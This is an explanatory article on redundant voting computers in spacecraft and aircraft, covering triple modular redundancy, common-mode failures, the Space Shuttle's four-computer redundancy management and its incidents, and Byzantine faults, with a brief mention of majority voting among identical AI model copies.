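# Redundant voting computers in spacecraft and aircraft, their common-mode failures, and majority voting among identical AI copies

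## Why critical machines carry several computers and take a vote

Redundant voting computers are groups of computers in one machine that do the same work at the same time, with a comparison step that discards the output of any one that goes wrong. Moon rockets, the Space Shuttle, airliners and submarines have all carried them. They protect well against a breakdown inside one computer but poorly against a fault that every computer in the group shares, such as a mistake in a program that all of them run. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several or all of the units fail together from one cause. The same problem now arises when people put a question to several copies of one AI model and take the majority answer, because the copies are identical.

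The need for redundant computers is clearest in a fly-by-wire aircraft. A computer processes every command from the pilot, and no mechanical link connects the cockpit controls to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail, so the pilot loses control if the computer is lost. Lala and Harper, in *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications*, put the highest acceptable probability of failure for safety-critical computers between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion per hour, with civil airliners at the strict end. In their worked example, a computer fails with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per hour and the target is 1 in a billion, so the system must be 100,000 times less likely to fail than the computer. An aerodynamically unstable fighter can go out of control if correct commands do not arrive every 40 to 100 milliseconds, which is too little time for a crew to find and replace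 a faulty computer.

One way to close the gap is to build a single very good computer. The Apollo command and lunar modules each had one guidance computer because they could not spare the weight for more. Its designers built all its logic from a single type of circuit, simple enough to test thoroughly. Lala and Harper report more than 100,000 hours of operation without a permanent failure. The Saturn V rocket that launched those spacecraft instead carried three copies of its critical circuits.

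### Faults, failures and votes

A fault is a defect in hardware, software or design, and a failure is the wrong or missing output it causes. A fault can exist long before it causes a failure, and some faults never cause one. For example, a memory bit stuck at 1 does no harm until a program needs a 0 there.

When two replicas, meaning two units that run the same program, produce different outputs, something has failed, but the comparison alone does not show which unit is wrong. Sklaroff, in *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers*, noted this limit for the case where only two of the Shuttle's computers were still working. A pair can still be useful where stopping is acceptable. Aircraft engine controllers typically have two computers, and if one fails, the engine shuts down while the other engines keep running. Engineers call such a system fail-safe, meaning that it may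 lose its function after a failure but ends in a safe condition. A fail-operational system keeps doing its full job after a failure. An automatic landing in zero visibility needs a fail-operational system, so, as Lala and Harper describe, the pilot breaks off the landing if the system is no longer fail-operational 100 feet above the runway.

Three replicas make a system fail-operational against one failure, because two healthy units outvote the bad one. The part that compares the outputs and passes on the result is the voter, and the whole arrangement is triple modular redundancy, or TMR. Butler (2008), in *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, a NASA introduction to the subject, describes several forms that the vote can take. Replicas that run in step on the same data should agree bit for bit, and the voter can simply take the majority. Replicas that read their sensors at slightly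 different moments give slightly different numbers, so the voter takes the middle one. If the bad value is one of the extremes, the middle value comes from a healthy unit; if the bad value is itself in the middle, it lies between two good ones and does little harm. Some machines have no separate voter and let each computer supply part of the force on an actuator, the device that moves a control surface, so that the healthy units overpower the failed one. Engineers say that the vote masks the failure, since nothing wrong reaches the output. (All this assumes that the healthy units receive consistent inputs.)

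After one failure, a three-unit system has only two working units left, and a vote between two units cannot settle a disagreement. Masking a second failure therefore takes a fourth unit and a step called reconfiguration, in which the system identifies the unit that disagrees with the others, ignores it from then on, and continues with the remaining three. If two of the four units fail before the system has removed either, the vote can split two against two. In Butler's example, two good processors output "true" for a command to release a parachute, two bad ones output "false", and the voter could easily pick the wrong value. Masking two simultaneous failures takes five units.

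The Shuttle carried four computers for this reason. They had to meet both definitions above, with full capability after any one failure and a safe return after any two. According to the NASA Office of Logic Design's *Redundancy*, the computers on a proposed space station were to work normally after any two failures and safely after any three.

Reconfiguration depends on finding the failed unit. Engineers use the term "coverage" for the probability of detecting a failure, given that one has occurred. Comparing three or more replicas gives high coverage with little overhead. A computer that tests only itself has lower coverage; Butler gives 98% as a typical requirement for built-in tests.

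### What a vote among three gains

Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out the benefit of voting, starting from an idea that they credited to the mathematician John von Neumann. Let p be the probability that one unit fails during the mission. Assume that the voter never fails and that the units fail independently, so that the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely. The system fails if two or three units fail. Any particular pair fails while the third unit survives with probability p²(1 − p), and there are three such pairs; all three units fail with probability p³. Adding these up gives

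P(system fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For small p the second term is negligible. With p = 0.0001, the figure in Lala and Harper's example, the failure probability is about 3 in 100 million, roughly 3,300 times lower than for one unit alone. That is still 30 times their target of 1 in a billion. Five units with a majority vote would meet the target, because three would have to fail, which has a probability of about 10p³, or 1 in 100 billion.

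TMR is more reliable than a single unit only when p is below one half. It requires 3p² − 2p³ < p, and dividing by p and rearranging gives (1 − 2p)(1 − p) > 0. At p = 0.5, voting makes no difference. At p = 0.6, the three-unit system fails with probability 0.648, because when each unit is usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often.

Good hardware can cross that line if it runs for long enough. A unit with a constant failure rate has an even chance of having failed after about 0.69 of its mean time to failure. From then on, three units and a vote are less reliable than one unit, because once one of the three has failed, the system needs both of the others to keep working instead of just one.

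Lyons and Vanderkulk proposed voting more often, on smaller parts of the computer. A computer that must run for its whole mean time to failure survives with probability 0.37. Using three complete copies with one vote at the end lowers that to 0.31, but dividing the computer into 60 modules, triplicating each one and voting on its output raises it to 0.95. Each copy of a module has less than a 2% chance of failing, and the system fails only if two copies of the same module fail. These figures assume perfect voters. Lyons and Vanderkulk also considered voters that can fail, and they triplicated the voters because a lone voter's failure would bring down the whole system. Every extra module needs more voting circuits, so beyond some point further division lowers reliability. With voting circuits of reliability 0.999, the best design had about 1,000 modules and a reliability of 0.988.

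The computer that steered the Saturn V used this scheme on a coarser scale. Its designers divided the logic into seven modules, each in three copies, with majority voters on the outputs. The NASA Office of Logic Design rates that logic section at about twenty times the reliability of a single-copy version over a 250-hour mission, with about three and a half times as many components. The memory needed only two copies because the computer could detect an error by checking each stored word against an extra parity bit, then switch to the other memory. Disagreement detectors in the logic section signalled the ground equipment whenever a voter's three inputs differed. These mattered most before launch, because voting masks a failed copy, and a rocket that launched with one copy already dead would have been less reliable than one with no redundancy.

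### When one cause strikes every unit

All of these gains come from multiplying p by p, which is valid only if the failures are independent. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) states that events A and B are independent if and only if the probability of both equals the probability of A times the probability of B. To try to make hardware failures independent, flight-computer designers give each computer its own power supply and clock, isolate the electrical connections between computers, and sometimes place them in different parts of the vehicle, so that a short circuit in one cannot spread. Lala and Harper argue that, with those precautions, random component failures in different computers can be treated as independent.

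Some causes of failure get past such barriers. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the study of these cases, since power stations also rely on duplicate equipment. The simplest tool to come out of that work is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures come from shared causes and strike every unit at once, while the remaining 1 − β occur independently. According to PTC's reliability software manual, *Common Cause Failure Models*, the model ignores failures that strike more than one unit but not the whole group.

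For three units and a vote, the probability of failure becomes approximately

βp + 3((1 − β)p)².

If p = 0.0001 again and 1% of failures are shared (β = 0.01), the independent part of the failure probability is still about 3 in 100 million. The shared part is 0.01 × 0.0001, or 1 in a million, more than thirty times as large. Compared with a single computer, voting made failure about 3,300 times less likely when all failures were independent, but now makes it only about 100 times less likely. The table extends the calculation to larger groups that also use majority voting.

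| Units | All failures independent | 1% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.03 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.002 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ |

In the first column of results, each extra pair of units cuts the risk by a factor of thousands. In the other two columns, adding units beyond the third barely reduces it. The term βp does not depend on the number of units, so adding more can't bring the risk below βp or improve on a single computer by more than a factor of 1/β. With p = 0.0001, shared failures add more risk to a three-unit system than independent ones once β exceeds 0.0003, or about one failure in 3,300. To reach the target of 1 in a billion, no more than one failure in 100,000 could be shared, however many computers the aircraft carried. If more are shared, the designer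 has to make each unit more reliable or give the units less in common.

The 1% is only an illustration. Analysts estimate β from records of past multiple failures, which are sparse for flight computers. Lala and Harper wrote in 1994 that models for predicting common-mode failures either did not exist or were too immature for practical use. The assumption that a shared cause disables every unit is also crude. A shared cause that disables exactly two units defeats a vote among three but not among five, so extra units do help against such causes. Reliability engineers have models that assign a separate probability to each number of simultaneous failures. For replicas running the same program, though, the assumption that all fail together is often close to the truth.

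A random fault, such as a worn-out transistor or a bit flipped by a stray particle, occurs in one unit and does not affect the others. A design fault is present before the machine first runs, and every copy has it. Butler's list of common causes includes software bugs, logical errors in a processor and errors by the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Lightning, heat and a shared power source can also disable several units together, but distance, shielding and separate supplies offer some defence against those. Putting two computers at opposite ends of an aircraft does not protect against an error in the program they both run.

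Exact voting makes the problem worse. Lala and Harper explain that replicas agree bit for bit only if they start in the same state, receive the same inputs and perform the same operations. Under those conditions, an input that triggers a software fault in one copy triggers it in all of them. All three copies then produce the same wrong output, and the voter passes it on because it detects no disagreement. For this kind of fault β is 1, so three computers fail as often as one.

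The logic that manages the redundancy can itself contain design faults. Butler reports that most of the problems found in flight tests of the AFTI F-16, an experimental version of the fighter, came from defects in that logic.

By 1994 Lala and Harper regarded the problem of random hardware faults as solved, and they named common-mode failures as the main remaining cause of failure in well-designed fault-tolerant computers. They saw no single cure and proposed three layers of defence: avoiding design faults through careful specification and mathematical proof, removing the remaining ones by testing, and building in ways for the program to recover from any that occur in flight. They calculated that if each layer caught 99% of the faults that reached it, about one in a million would get through all three. They admitted that this was not a rigorous analysis. Multiplying the three miss rates assumes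 that the layers miss faults independently, but a designer and a tester who work from the same mistaken specification are likely to miss the same fault.

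## How the Shuttle's four identical computers checked one another

During launch and reentry, four of the Space Shuttle's five computers ran the same flight program at the same time, while the fifth stood by with backup software that a separate team had written. NASA called each machine a general-purpose computer, or GPC, and the four working together the redundant set. An early plan had all five computers voting. *Computers in Spaceflight*, a history of NASA's onboard computers (Tomayko, 1988), recounts that the agency settled for four to save money and time, and made the fifth, which it had already bought, the backup. Planners relied on projections for fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computer failures would destroy three aircraft per million flights with three computers and four per billion with four. Such a large difference is plausible only if the computers fail independently.

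With four computers, the system had to remove the first failed unit before a second failed. NASA accepted that two failures in very quick succession could defeat the design. Boykin, Thibodeau and Schneider point out in *Evolution of Shuttle Avionics Redundancy Management/Fault Tolerance* that a five-way vote would have made the search for failed units unnecessary.

The Skylab space station used a simpler scheme, with one computer working and another on standby, and switching between them could take up to 2.75 seconds. The Shuttle had to recover in less than one second during launch and reentry, so NASA kept all four computers active, and the healthy ones carried on if one failed. *Shuttle Architecture and Identical Inputs* (Cox, 2007), a contractor's presentation, states the premise behind this design, which is that identical computers that receive identical inputs and execute identical instructions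 will compute identical outputs. If this premise holds, a difference between two computers means that at least one has gone wrong. Agreement does not rule out an error in the program, because all four computers would share it.

### One control cycle

The programs that steered the Shuttle ran 25 times a second, in 40-millisecond cycles, according to Carlow's *Architecture of the Space Shuttle Primary Avionics Software System*. Carlow worked at IBM, which wrote that software.

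The computers first read the sensors over data buses, which are cables that many devices share. Eight buses carried flight-critical traffic, and each GPC commanded two of them, which put it in charge of about a quarter of the sensors and steering devices. *Data Processing*, a NASA description of the system, gives the example of the rate gyros, which measure how fast the vehicle is turning. GPC 1 requested a reading from gyro 1 over bus 1. The other three GPCs had only their receivers switched on for that bus, a setting NASA called listen mode, and they received the reply at the same moment. GPCs 2, 3 and 4 requested readings from their own gyros in the same way. Every GPC received all four readings, but none could interfere with a bus that another GPC commanded.

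A reading could still arrive garbled at one computer and clean at the others. After each transfer, the GPCs exchanged codes showing whether it had succeeded, so that all of them accepted or rejected the same data. If only one GPC reported an error, the software attributed the fault to that GPC; if several did, it attributed the fault to the bus or the device. Errors counted against a computer only after two in a row. *GPC PRACA History Relating to STS‐135 Anomaly*, a NASA compilation of computer problem reports, includes a January 1993 case at the Kennedy Space Center in which GPC 2 logged one bad transfer that GPCs 3, 4 and 5 had received correctly. GPC 2 reached the next checkpoint on time, and none of the others voted against it. These checks did not cover every way computers can receive different data, as NASA learned before the launch of STS-124.

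The software then combined the redundant readings, normally by taking a middle value. The first version took the middle of three gyro readings and kept the fourth gyro in reserve. The Shuttle usually flew steadily, so a gyro stuck at zero gave nearly the same reading as a working one, and the software did not detect the failure. If a second gyro also stuck at zero, the middle reading would be zero whatever the vehicle did. Boykin and colleagues describe how, as the vehicle began to turn, the comparison would identify the one working gyro in use as failed, replace it with the fourth, and then reject the fourth as well. The vehicle would become unstable. Engineers found the problem through analysis and simulation. Their first correction used all four readings, but with two gyros stuck at zero it could quadruple the steering thrusters' fuel use, so they revised the method again.

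The four computers had to stay in step. The designers at first expected to let them run separately and compare answers now and then, but their clock oscillators differed slightly, and the computers soon drifted out of step. Engineers at the Draper Laboratory suggested making the computers wait for one another at every input and output, and the designers later added waiting points wherever the software moved from one process to another. At each of these synchronization points, each computer stopped, sent a three-bit code to the others and waited up to 4 milliseconds for matching codes. The code 010 meant that an input or output had finished without error, and 011 meant that it had finished with one. If a computer was late or sent the wrong code, the others declared it failed and carried on without it.

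The computers synchronized about 350 times a second, or 14 times in each 40-millisecond cycle, because of how their operating system scheduled tasks. Rockwell, which built the Shuttle orbiter, wanted each task to have a fixed time slot, which would have required only one synchronization per cycle. IBM, with NASA's backing, chose a system in which an urgent task could interrupt a less urgent one. If the interruption came at a slightly different moment in one computer, that computer might use an old value where the others used a new one. To prevent this, the computers had to synchronize wherever one process used data from another. Rockwell argued from 1973 to 1975 that IBM's approach would never work.

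The GPCs then computed their steering commands and checked one another's results. Comparing every command separately would have taken too much computer and bus time, so each GPC added its critical commands into a single number, the compare word, and sent that to the others. Each GPC compared the words it received with its own, bit by bit. Sklaroff wrote in 1976 that this method used less than 0.2% of the processor's capacity and detected nearly all faults, and that two mismatches in a row counted as a failure. Tomayko, writing after the Shuttle had flown, says it took three mismatches in a row and that the computers exchanged compare words 6.25 times a second. The design may have changed in between. By Tomayko's figures, a computer could send wrong commands for about a third of a second before the others declared it failed.

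If a GPC did not request data on its own bus within a set time after synchronization, the other computers counted that as a failure too.

A general-purpose computer (GPC) that found a failure in another set a failure vote against it. The vote lit a lamp in the cockpit and also went to the suspected computer. Each GPC contained a small circuit, separate from its main processor, that counted the votes against it and signalled a failure when it received two or more. Sklaroff used dedicated hardware for the count because a failed computer might not report its own failure. He left the comparison in software because a computer too damaged to test the others correctly would probably produce wrong outputs as well, and the others would vote against it.

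The two-vote threshold prevents one faulty computer from causing a healthy one to be judged faulty. If one GPC fails and its compare word matches none of the others, it votes against all three healthy GPCs, and each of them votes against it. Each healthy GPC then has one vote against it, which is below the threshold, while the failed GPC has three.

| GPCs in the set | Votes against the failed GPC | Votes against each healthy GPC | Outcome |
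|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | The failed GPC is identifiable |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | The failed GPC is identifiable |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Only the disagreement is visible |

### Actuators as voters

The failure votes only reported a problem, so a bad command could still leave the computer. The actuators on the control surfaces outvoted it. Each actuator had four hydraulic channels, and each channel took its commands from a different GPC over a different bus. All four channels pushed on the same mechanism, which added their forces together. If GPC 3 commanded a movement to the left and the other three commanded one to the right, three channels overpowered the fourth.

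The disagreement caused a difference in hydraulic pressure in the odd channel. If the difference stayed too large for a set time, the actuator bypassed that channel so that the others no longer pushed against it. With only two channels in use, the actuator bypassed neither, because the faulty one could not be identified from the pressure. The two then pushed against each other in a standoff until the crew reset one.

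Sklaroff thought this made the rest of the design practical. A computer could send wrong commands indefinitely without affecting the flight, so the others did not have to catch it immediately. Lala and Harper's unstable fighter could not have tolerated wrong commands for a third of a second. Moving the vote to the actuators also kept the software small. Tomayko reports that the redundancy programs took 5% or 6% of each processor's capacity, which covers much more than Sklaroff's compare word.

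Other equipment combined the four computers' commands differently. The controllers for the explosive devices that separated the rocket stages compared the four commands and also checked the timing of the "arm" and "fire" signals. Each main engine had only three command lines. Two lines each carried one computer's commands, and the third carried whichever command arrived first from the other two computers. If the two computers with their own lines both failed, the Shuttle would lose its interface to that engine, so engine control was not protected against every pair of computer failures.

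### Why the crew decided on removal

The crew saw the votes on a five-by-five grid of lights, with a row and a column for each GPC. Each computer lit its own row, using yellow for a failure in itself and white for a failure in another computer. If GPC 3 failed, the other computers' votes against it would appear in column 3, and any votes it cast against them would appear in row 3. The pilots also received audio alarms and messages on their screens, and then decided whether to switch the computer off.

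A GPC could shut itself down if its built-in tests found a failure, but no computer or group of computers could shut down another. Tomayko explains that with automatic shutdown, a software fault common to all the GPCs could turn them all off. For example, a mistake in the comparison program would be present in every copy and could make every GPC vote against the rest. Two simultaneous hardware failures could have a similar effect. If two failed GPCs each voted against all the others, each healthy GPC would receive two votes, enough to mark it as failed. The crew would then see all four computers marked as failed, even though two were working.

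The designers were just as wary of letting one computer take over another's work. After a failure, every GPC, including the failed one, kept commanding its assigned buses until the crew changed the assignments. One design concern Cox lists is that a faulty computer could gain more control over the vehicle. An early plan to switch automatically to a backup system had met the same objection, because a software fault could trigger the switch when nothing was wrong.

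NASA even gave up some error detection for this reason. The unit that handled each GPC's input and output had parity checks on its stored data, but the flight software left them disabled. Ground tests had shown that certain faults in a device on a bus could set off the checks in several GPCs at once. According to *GPC PRACA History Relating to STS‐135 Anomaly*, the program's managers preferred to go without the checks rather than risk losing several computers to one outside fault.

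Since the actuators could hold off one bad computer, the crew had time to decide what to do and could wait before bringing a computer back. Some failures are transient, meaning that nothing in the computer is broken and reloading the program restores it. Sklaroff calculated that if transient failures were twice as common as permanent ones, never restoring a computer would make loss of the whole set 16 times as likely as restoring it continually. Restoring computers only during quiet periods in orbit would make it 1.6 times as likely. He therefore saw no need for automatic recovery during launch or reentry, when it would add work and complexity at the worst time.

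Human control also had drawbacks. Boykin and colleagues count about 700 pages of crew procedures for malfunctions and 255 documented exceptions to the two-failure requirement in the orbiter's electronics. They suggest that using five of each unit might have been cheaper overall than analysing every combination of failures in a four-unit design.

### When only two computers remained

NASA set three standards for finding a failed computer, depending on how many others were available to check it. Before a computer joined the redundant set, it had to pass self-tests with at least 96% coverage. Once four were flying together, the system had to identify the first two failures with certainty. For the third, when two computers were left, it needed only as much coverage as a small share of memory and processor time would allow.

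When only two computers were left, each had to test itself to settle a disagreement. Sklaroff's figures cover only the central processor. Its built-in hardware checks detected 36.9% of failures. Adding a watchdog timer, which raises an alarm when the program stops resetting it on schedule, brought this to 68.5%, and a short test routine brought it to 88.7%. A longer test program reached 96.8%, but it took 1.3 milliseconds, compared with 0.15 for the short routine, and he judged it too slow to run in flight. It was used instead to check a GPC before it joined the set.

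If coverage falls to 50%, the second computer adds nothing. Let s be the probability that one computer survives the rest of the flight, and c the probability that the system correctly identifies and removes the first of the two to fail. At least one of the two fails with probability 1 − s², and the pair is then lost with probability 1 − c. If the system does remove the right computer, the pair is lost only if the other one fails too, and both fail with probability (1 − s)². Adding the two cases gives

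P(pair fails) = (1 − c)(1 − s²) + c(1 − s)² = (1 − s)[1 − (2c − 1)s].

At c = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, leaving 1 − s, the probability that a single computer fails. A coin toss would give the same coverage: when two computers disagree, switching one off at random removes the right one half the time. Below 50%, the crew would do better to switch one off in advance. (Sklaroff's own formula also allows for false alarms.)

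For a typical Shuttle mission, Sklaroff calculated that perfect coverage in the two-computer phase would make loss of the set 5.5 times less likely than 50% coverage would. The risk falls linearly as coverage rises, so 88.7% coverage would make loss about 2.7 times less likely than 50% coverage, if the whole computer did as well as its processor. He also says that never removing a failed computer is 5.5 times worse than running just one. That figure seems to be a mistake, because his formula allows a factor of two at most.

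Self-tests also missed failures in practice. NASA Office of Logic Design's *Shuttle ALT Flight 1A* describes a GPC that stopped during preflight checks in June 1977, though its built-in test equipment indicated no error. In a laboratory in 1990, a bad memory chip made a GPC spend too long in a loop and fall out of synchronization. Engineers noted that the standard acceptance test might have missed the fault, which would show up only when the computer ran in a redundant set.

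### The record of single-computer faults

The design was first tested in 1977, before the Shuttle reached orbit, when a Boeing 747 carried the prototype *Enterprise* up and released it to glide down. As it separated, one GPC stopped processing, the other computers voted it out, and the pilots landed safely. The NASA Office of Logic Design traces the failure to a faulty solder joint, which engineers confirmed by reproducing the failure under low-level vibration. Tomayko reports that the landing did much to persuade the astronauts that the concept worked. An experimental F-8 aircraft with three of the same computers had also kept flying through several single-computer failures.

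A vote shows which position's output disagrees but not why. NASA's *Repair of a Failed Component* (1991) describes a case in which the other computers voted out the GPC in position 2 of an orbiter. Technicians swapped it with another GPC, which failed in the same position. The cause was a fractured solder joint on a pin at that position.

Two GPCs failed six minutes apart on 8 December 1983, during STS-9, a ten-day flight of *Columbia*. According to the European Space Agency's *Spacelab 1 factsheet*, each stopped when the orbiter's thrusters fired. An unattributed mission log, *sts 9 columbia* (1993), lists the failures at 11:10 and 11:16 and has the second computer running again at 13:35. The commander, John Young, let the orbiter drift while engineers on the ground investigated, and he landed about eight hours late. In orbit NASA often kept only two GPCs in the redundant set and gave the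 others different jobs, so if both failed, the set had no computers left. The crew could wait for hours while drifting in orbit, but they could not have done so during reentry.

ESA attributes the failures to solder that the thrusters shook loose and that shorted a processor board. Its factsheet is not an engineering report, but the explanation resembles the vibration fault of 1977. The timing also suggests that the failures were not a coincidence. If each computer failed at random once in 10,000 hours, the rate in Lala and Harper's example, the chance that any of the other four would fail within six minutes of the first is about 1 in 25,000. Although each computer had its own hardware, they apparently shared a weakness and the jolt that exposed it. STS-9 therefore gives little support for the assumption that hardware failures in separate computers are independent. The voting scheme could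 handle two failures six minutes apart, but it was not guaranteed to handle two in the same second.

Faults caused by radiation are closer to the random, isolated kind that voting handles best. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in one memory chip without affecting any other computer. NASA protected each GPC's main memory with error-correcting codes and with hardware that checked and repaired the whole memory every 1.67 seconds. The processor's small working memory had no such protection, because adding it would have slowed the processor and used more space and power. Of its 1,024 registers, 296 held values that stayed the same throughout a flight, so a flipped bit there would remain until someone switched the computer off and on.

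On STS-103 in December 1999 and STS-92 in October 2000, GPC 1 seemed to work normally until after landing, when it failed to change to standby mode. Engineers concluded that radiation had probably corrupted a value that the computer used to set a timer during that change. For STS-103 they simulated the fault and saw the same symptoms, but for STS-92 they relied mainly on ruling out other causes. The voting did not detect either fault because the corrupted value had not affected any flight command. Sklaroff designed the system to detect wrong outputs rather than hidden faults, since only an output could harm the vehicle. A fault can therefore go unnoticed in one computer until the program needs the affected part.

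The four computers did not always behave identically, even when their hardware was apparently sound. As the crew of STS-51 formed the redundant set for reentry in September 1993, GPC 3 failed to synchronize. Investigators found no evidence of a hardware failure and never settled on a cause, though their best guess was a quirk in how each computer decided which display units to check. The problem affected only GPC 3 and did not return, so the other computers may have voted out a computer with sound hardware.

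In March 1994, NASA examined a flaw in the processor design that was present in every GPC. When certain serious errors interrupted the processor, the flaw could corrupt the bits that told the program which branch to take next. Reviewers concluded that only another failure could trigger the flaw and decided not to fix it. They expected it to disable one GPC at most, unless the trigger was a software error.

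## When healthy computers disagree: inconsistent inputs and Byzantine faults

The Shuttle's four computers checked one another on the assumption that identical computers with identical inputs produce identical outputs. The system treated a mismatch as a sign that a computer had failed. But different inputs can also cause a mismatch, and a vote can then remove computers that are working correctly.

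In 2008, four healthy Shuttle computers came to disagree with one another while NASA was preparing for mission STS-124. *System Agreement Failures*, a NASA collection of such cases, reports that GPC 4 disagreed with the other three at 12:12 GMT on 13 May, during the loading of hypergolic fuel, which ignites on contact with its oxidizer. Three seconds later GPC 2 disagreed with all the others, so the 3-1 split became 2-1-1. The launch team had to stop the countdown. During troubleshooting GPCs 1 and 3 also came to disagree, which made the split 1-1-1-1.

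The fault was in a data unit called FA2, one of the boxes that gather signals from equipment around the vehicle and relay them to the GPCs over a shared bus. A diode in the unit had cracked straight across the path of the current. Two conductors with a gap between them form a capacitor, so the cracked diode had in effect become one. It took time to charge, so the signal for the first bits of each message was too small.

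### How one signal can be both 0 and 1

A receiver in a digital circuit turns each voltage into a bit by comparing it with a threshold. The threshold varies between receivers because of differences in manufacturing, temperature and supply voltage. Suppose a normal pulse is 10 units high, one receiver counts anything above 4 units as a 1, and another needs 5. Both read normal pulses correctly, so nobody would notice the difference. But if a damaged transmitter sends a pulse of 4.5 units, the first receiver reads a 1 and the second a 0. In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, a set of slides on rare failures, Honeywell engineer Driscoll calls such a signal a logical "1/2".

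The symptoms suggest that GPC 4 had the least sensitive receiver and lost the weakened bits first. As the crack widened and the pulses shrank, GPC 2 began to lose them too, and eventually GPCs 1 and 3 were also receiving different sets of messages, although each computer worked correctly on the data it had.

A clean break in the diode would have done less harm than the bad messages, which came 25 times a second. All four GPCs would have missed the same messages, and their software would have identified the bus or the data unit as faulty. NASA's designers had written separate rules for errors that only some of the computers detected, but those rules could remove healthy computers when the sender was at fault.

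Something similar had happened years earlier in a laboratory, where a technician fitted resistors of the wrong value to the end of a data bus. Signals reflected back along the cable and formed a standing wave, which was strong at some fixed points and weak at others. Two GPCs happened to connect at strong points and two at weak ones, so the computers split 2-2, which no vote can settle. According to Driscoll, single faults on a data bus brought down the Shuttle's four-computer set several times, with a different cause each time.

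Engineers call a fault Byzantine if it presents different information to different observers. The cause can be as ordinary as a cracked diode. Driscoll doubts that switching to the Shuttle's backup computer would have helped in 2008.

### Why three units cannot tolerate one Byzantine fault

The name comes from a story in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), set out the difficulty. Several generals have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. A solution must meet two conditions:

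- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

In a computer system, the commander is whichever unit holds a value that the others need, such as a sensor reading, and the lieutenants are the units that use it. A traitor is a faulty unit, which may send any message to any other unit.

Engineers had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one, because the two good ones would outvote it. Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that three are not enough if the faulty one sends inconsistent information. The argument uses only a commander and two lieutenants, with at most one traitor among the three.

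Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 tells him the order was "retreat". Lieutenant 2 may be a traitor misreporting a loyal commander's order, in which case Lieutenant 1 must attack to satisfy the second condition. Or the commander may be a traitor who sent each lieutenant a different order. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who receives "retreat" from the commander must retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. So if the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats, which violates the first condition.

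More rounds of messages don't help, because a traitor who lies consistently keeps the two cases indistinguishable. Lamport and colleagues warn readers not to trust informal arguments of this kind, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They refer to a rigorous proof of this result.

The result extends to larger groups. If some procedure let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could divide the 3f roles among themselves and act out the procedure, each playing f roles. A single traitor would control only f roles, so the procedure would succeed and three generals would have coped with one traitor, which is impossible. Tolerating f Byzantine faults therefore takes at least 3f + 1 participants. Lala and Harper's laboratory, Draper, had found the same rule in 1973 while designing fault-tolerant clocks, but its engineers did not realize that data messages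 could fail in the same way.

### How four units reach agreement

Four generals can cope with one traitor by exchanging messages in two rounds. In the first round, the commander sends his order to each of the three lieutenants. In the second, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received. Each lieutenant then has three reports, counting his own, and follows the majority, or retreats if there is none.

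When a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant receives the true order twice, from the commander and from the other loyal lieutenant, and at most one false report. When the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they received. If he sent "attack" to two of them and "retreat" to the third, each has two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", so all three attack.

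In 2008 the data unit FA2 corresponded to the traitorous commander, and the four GPCs to loyal lieutenants. A second round of exchange would have given every GPC the same four reports of each message. If three reports were good and one was damaged, every GPC would have used the good value, and if two were good and two damaged, every GPC would have used the same default. The Shuttle would have had one bad data unit and four computers in agreement. Lala and Harper note that the Shuttle had enough computers and connections for this when all four were running. It also used a two-round exchange for some inputs that the designers considered critical, but the theory requires one for every input.

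The requirements grow quickly with the number of faults, f. A system needs 3f + 1 units, 2f + 1 separate paths between units, f + 1 rounds of exchange, and a limit on how far the units can drift apart in time. The last column of the table counts the messages that Lamport and colleagues' procedure needs to distribute a single value.

| Faults tolerated | Units if all receive the same inputs | Units if faults may be Byzantine | Rounds | Messages per value |
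|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 156 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 3,609 |

The 3f + 1 bound applies to what Lamport and colleagues call oral messages, whose contents the sender controls completely, as with ordinary messages between computers. If every general signs his orders and nobody can forge a signature, a lieutenant cannot misreport what the commander sent. In the three-general case, the lieutenants would show each other two conflicting orders, both signed by the commander, and would know that he was the traitor. With signatures, the generals can agree however many traitors there are. A system that also votes on its results still needs a healthy majority, and therefore 2f + 1 units.

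### Whether such faults are common enough to matter

Lala and Harper use the reliability target to justify protection against Byzantine faults, which some engineers consider excessive because such strange failures seem unlikely in practice. In Lala and Harper's example, the system must be 100,000 times less likely to fail than one computer, so no more than about one fault in 100,000 can get past the protection. A designer who protects only against a list of expected failures must convince a regulator that the list is that complete, which is unnecessary if the design assumes a faulty unit might do anything. The designer then needs to show only that the system has enough units, paths, rounds and synchronization.

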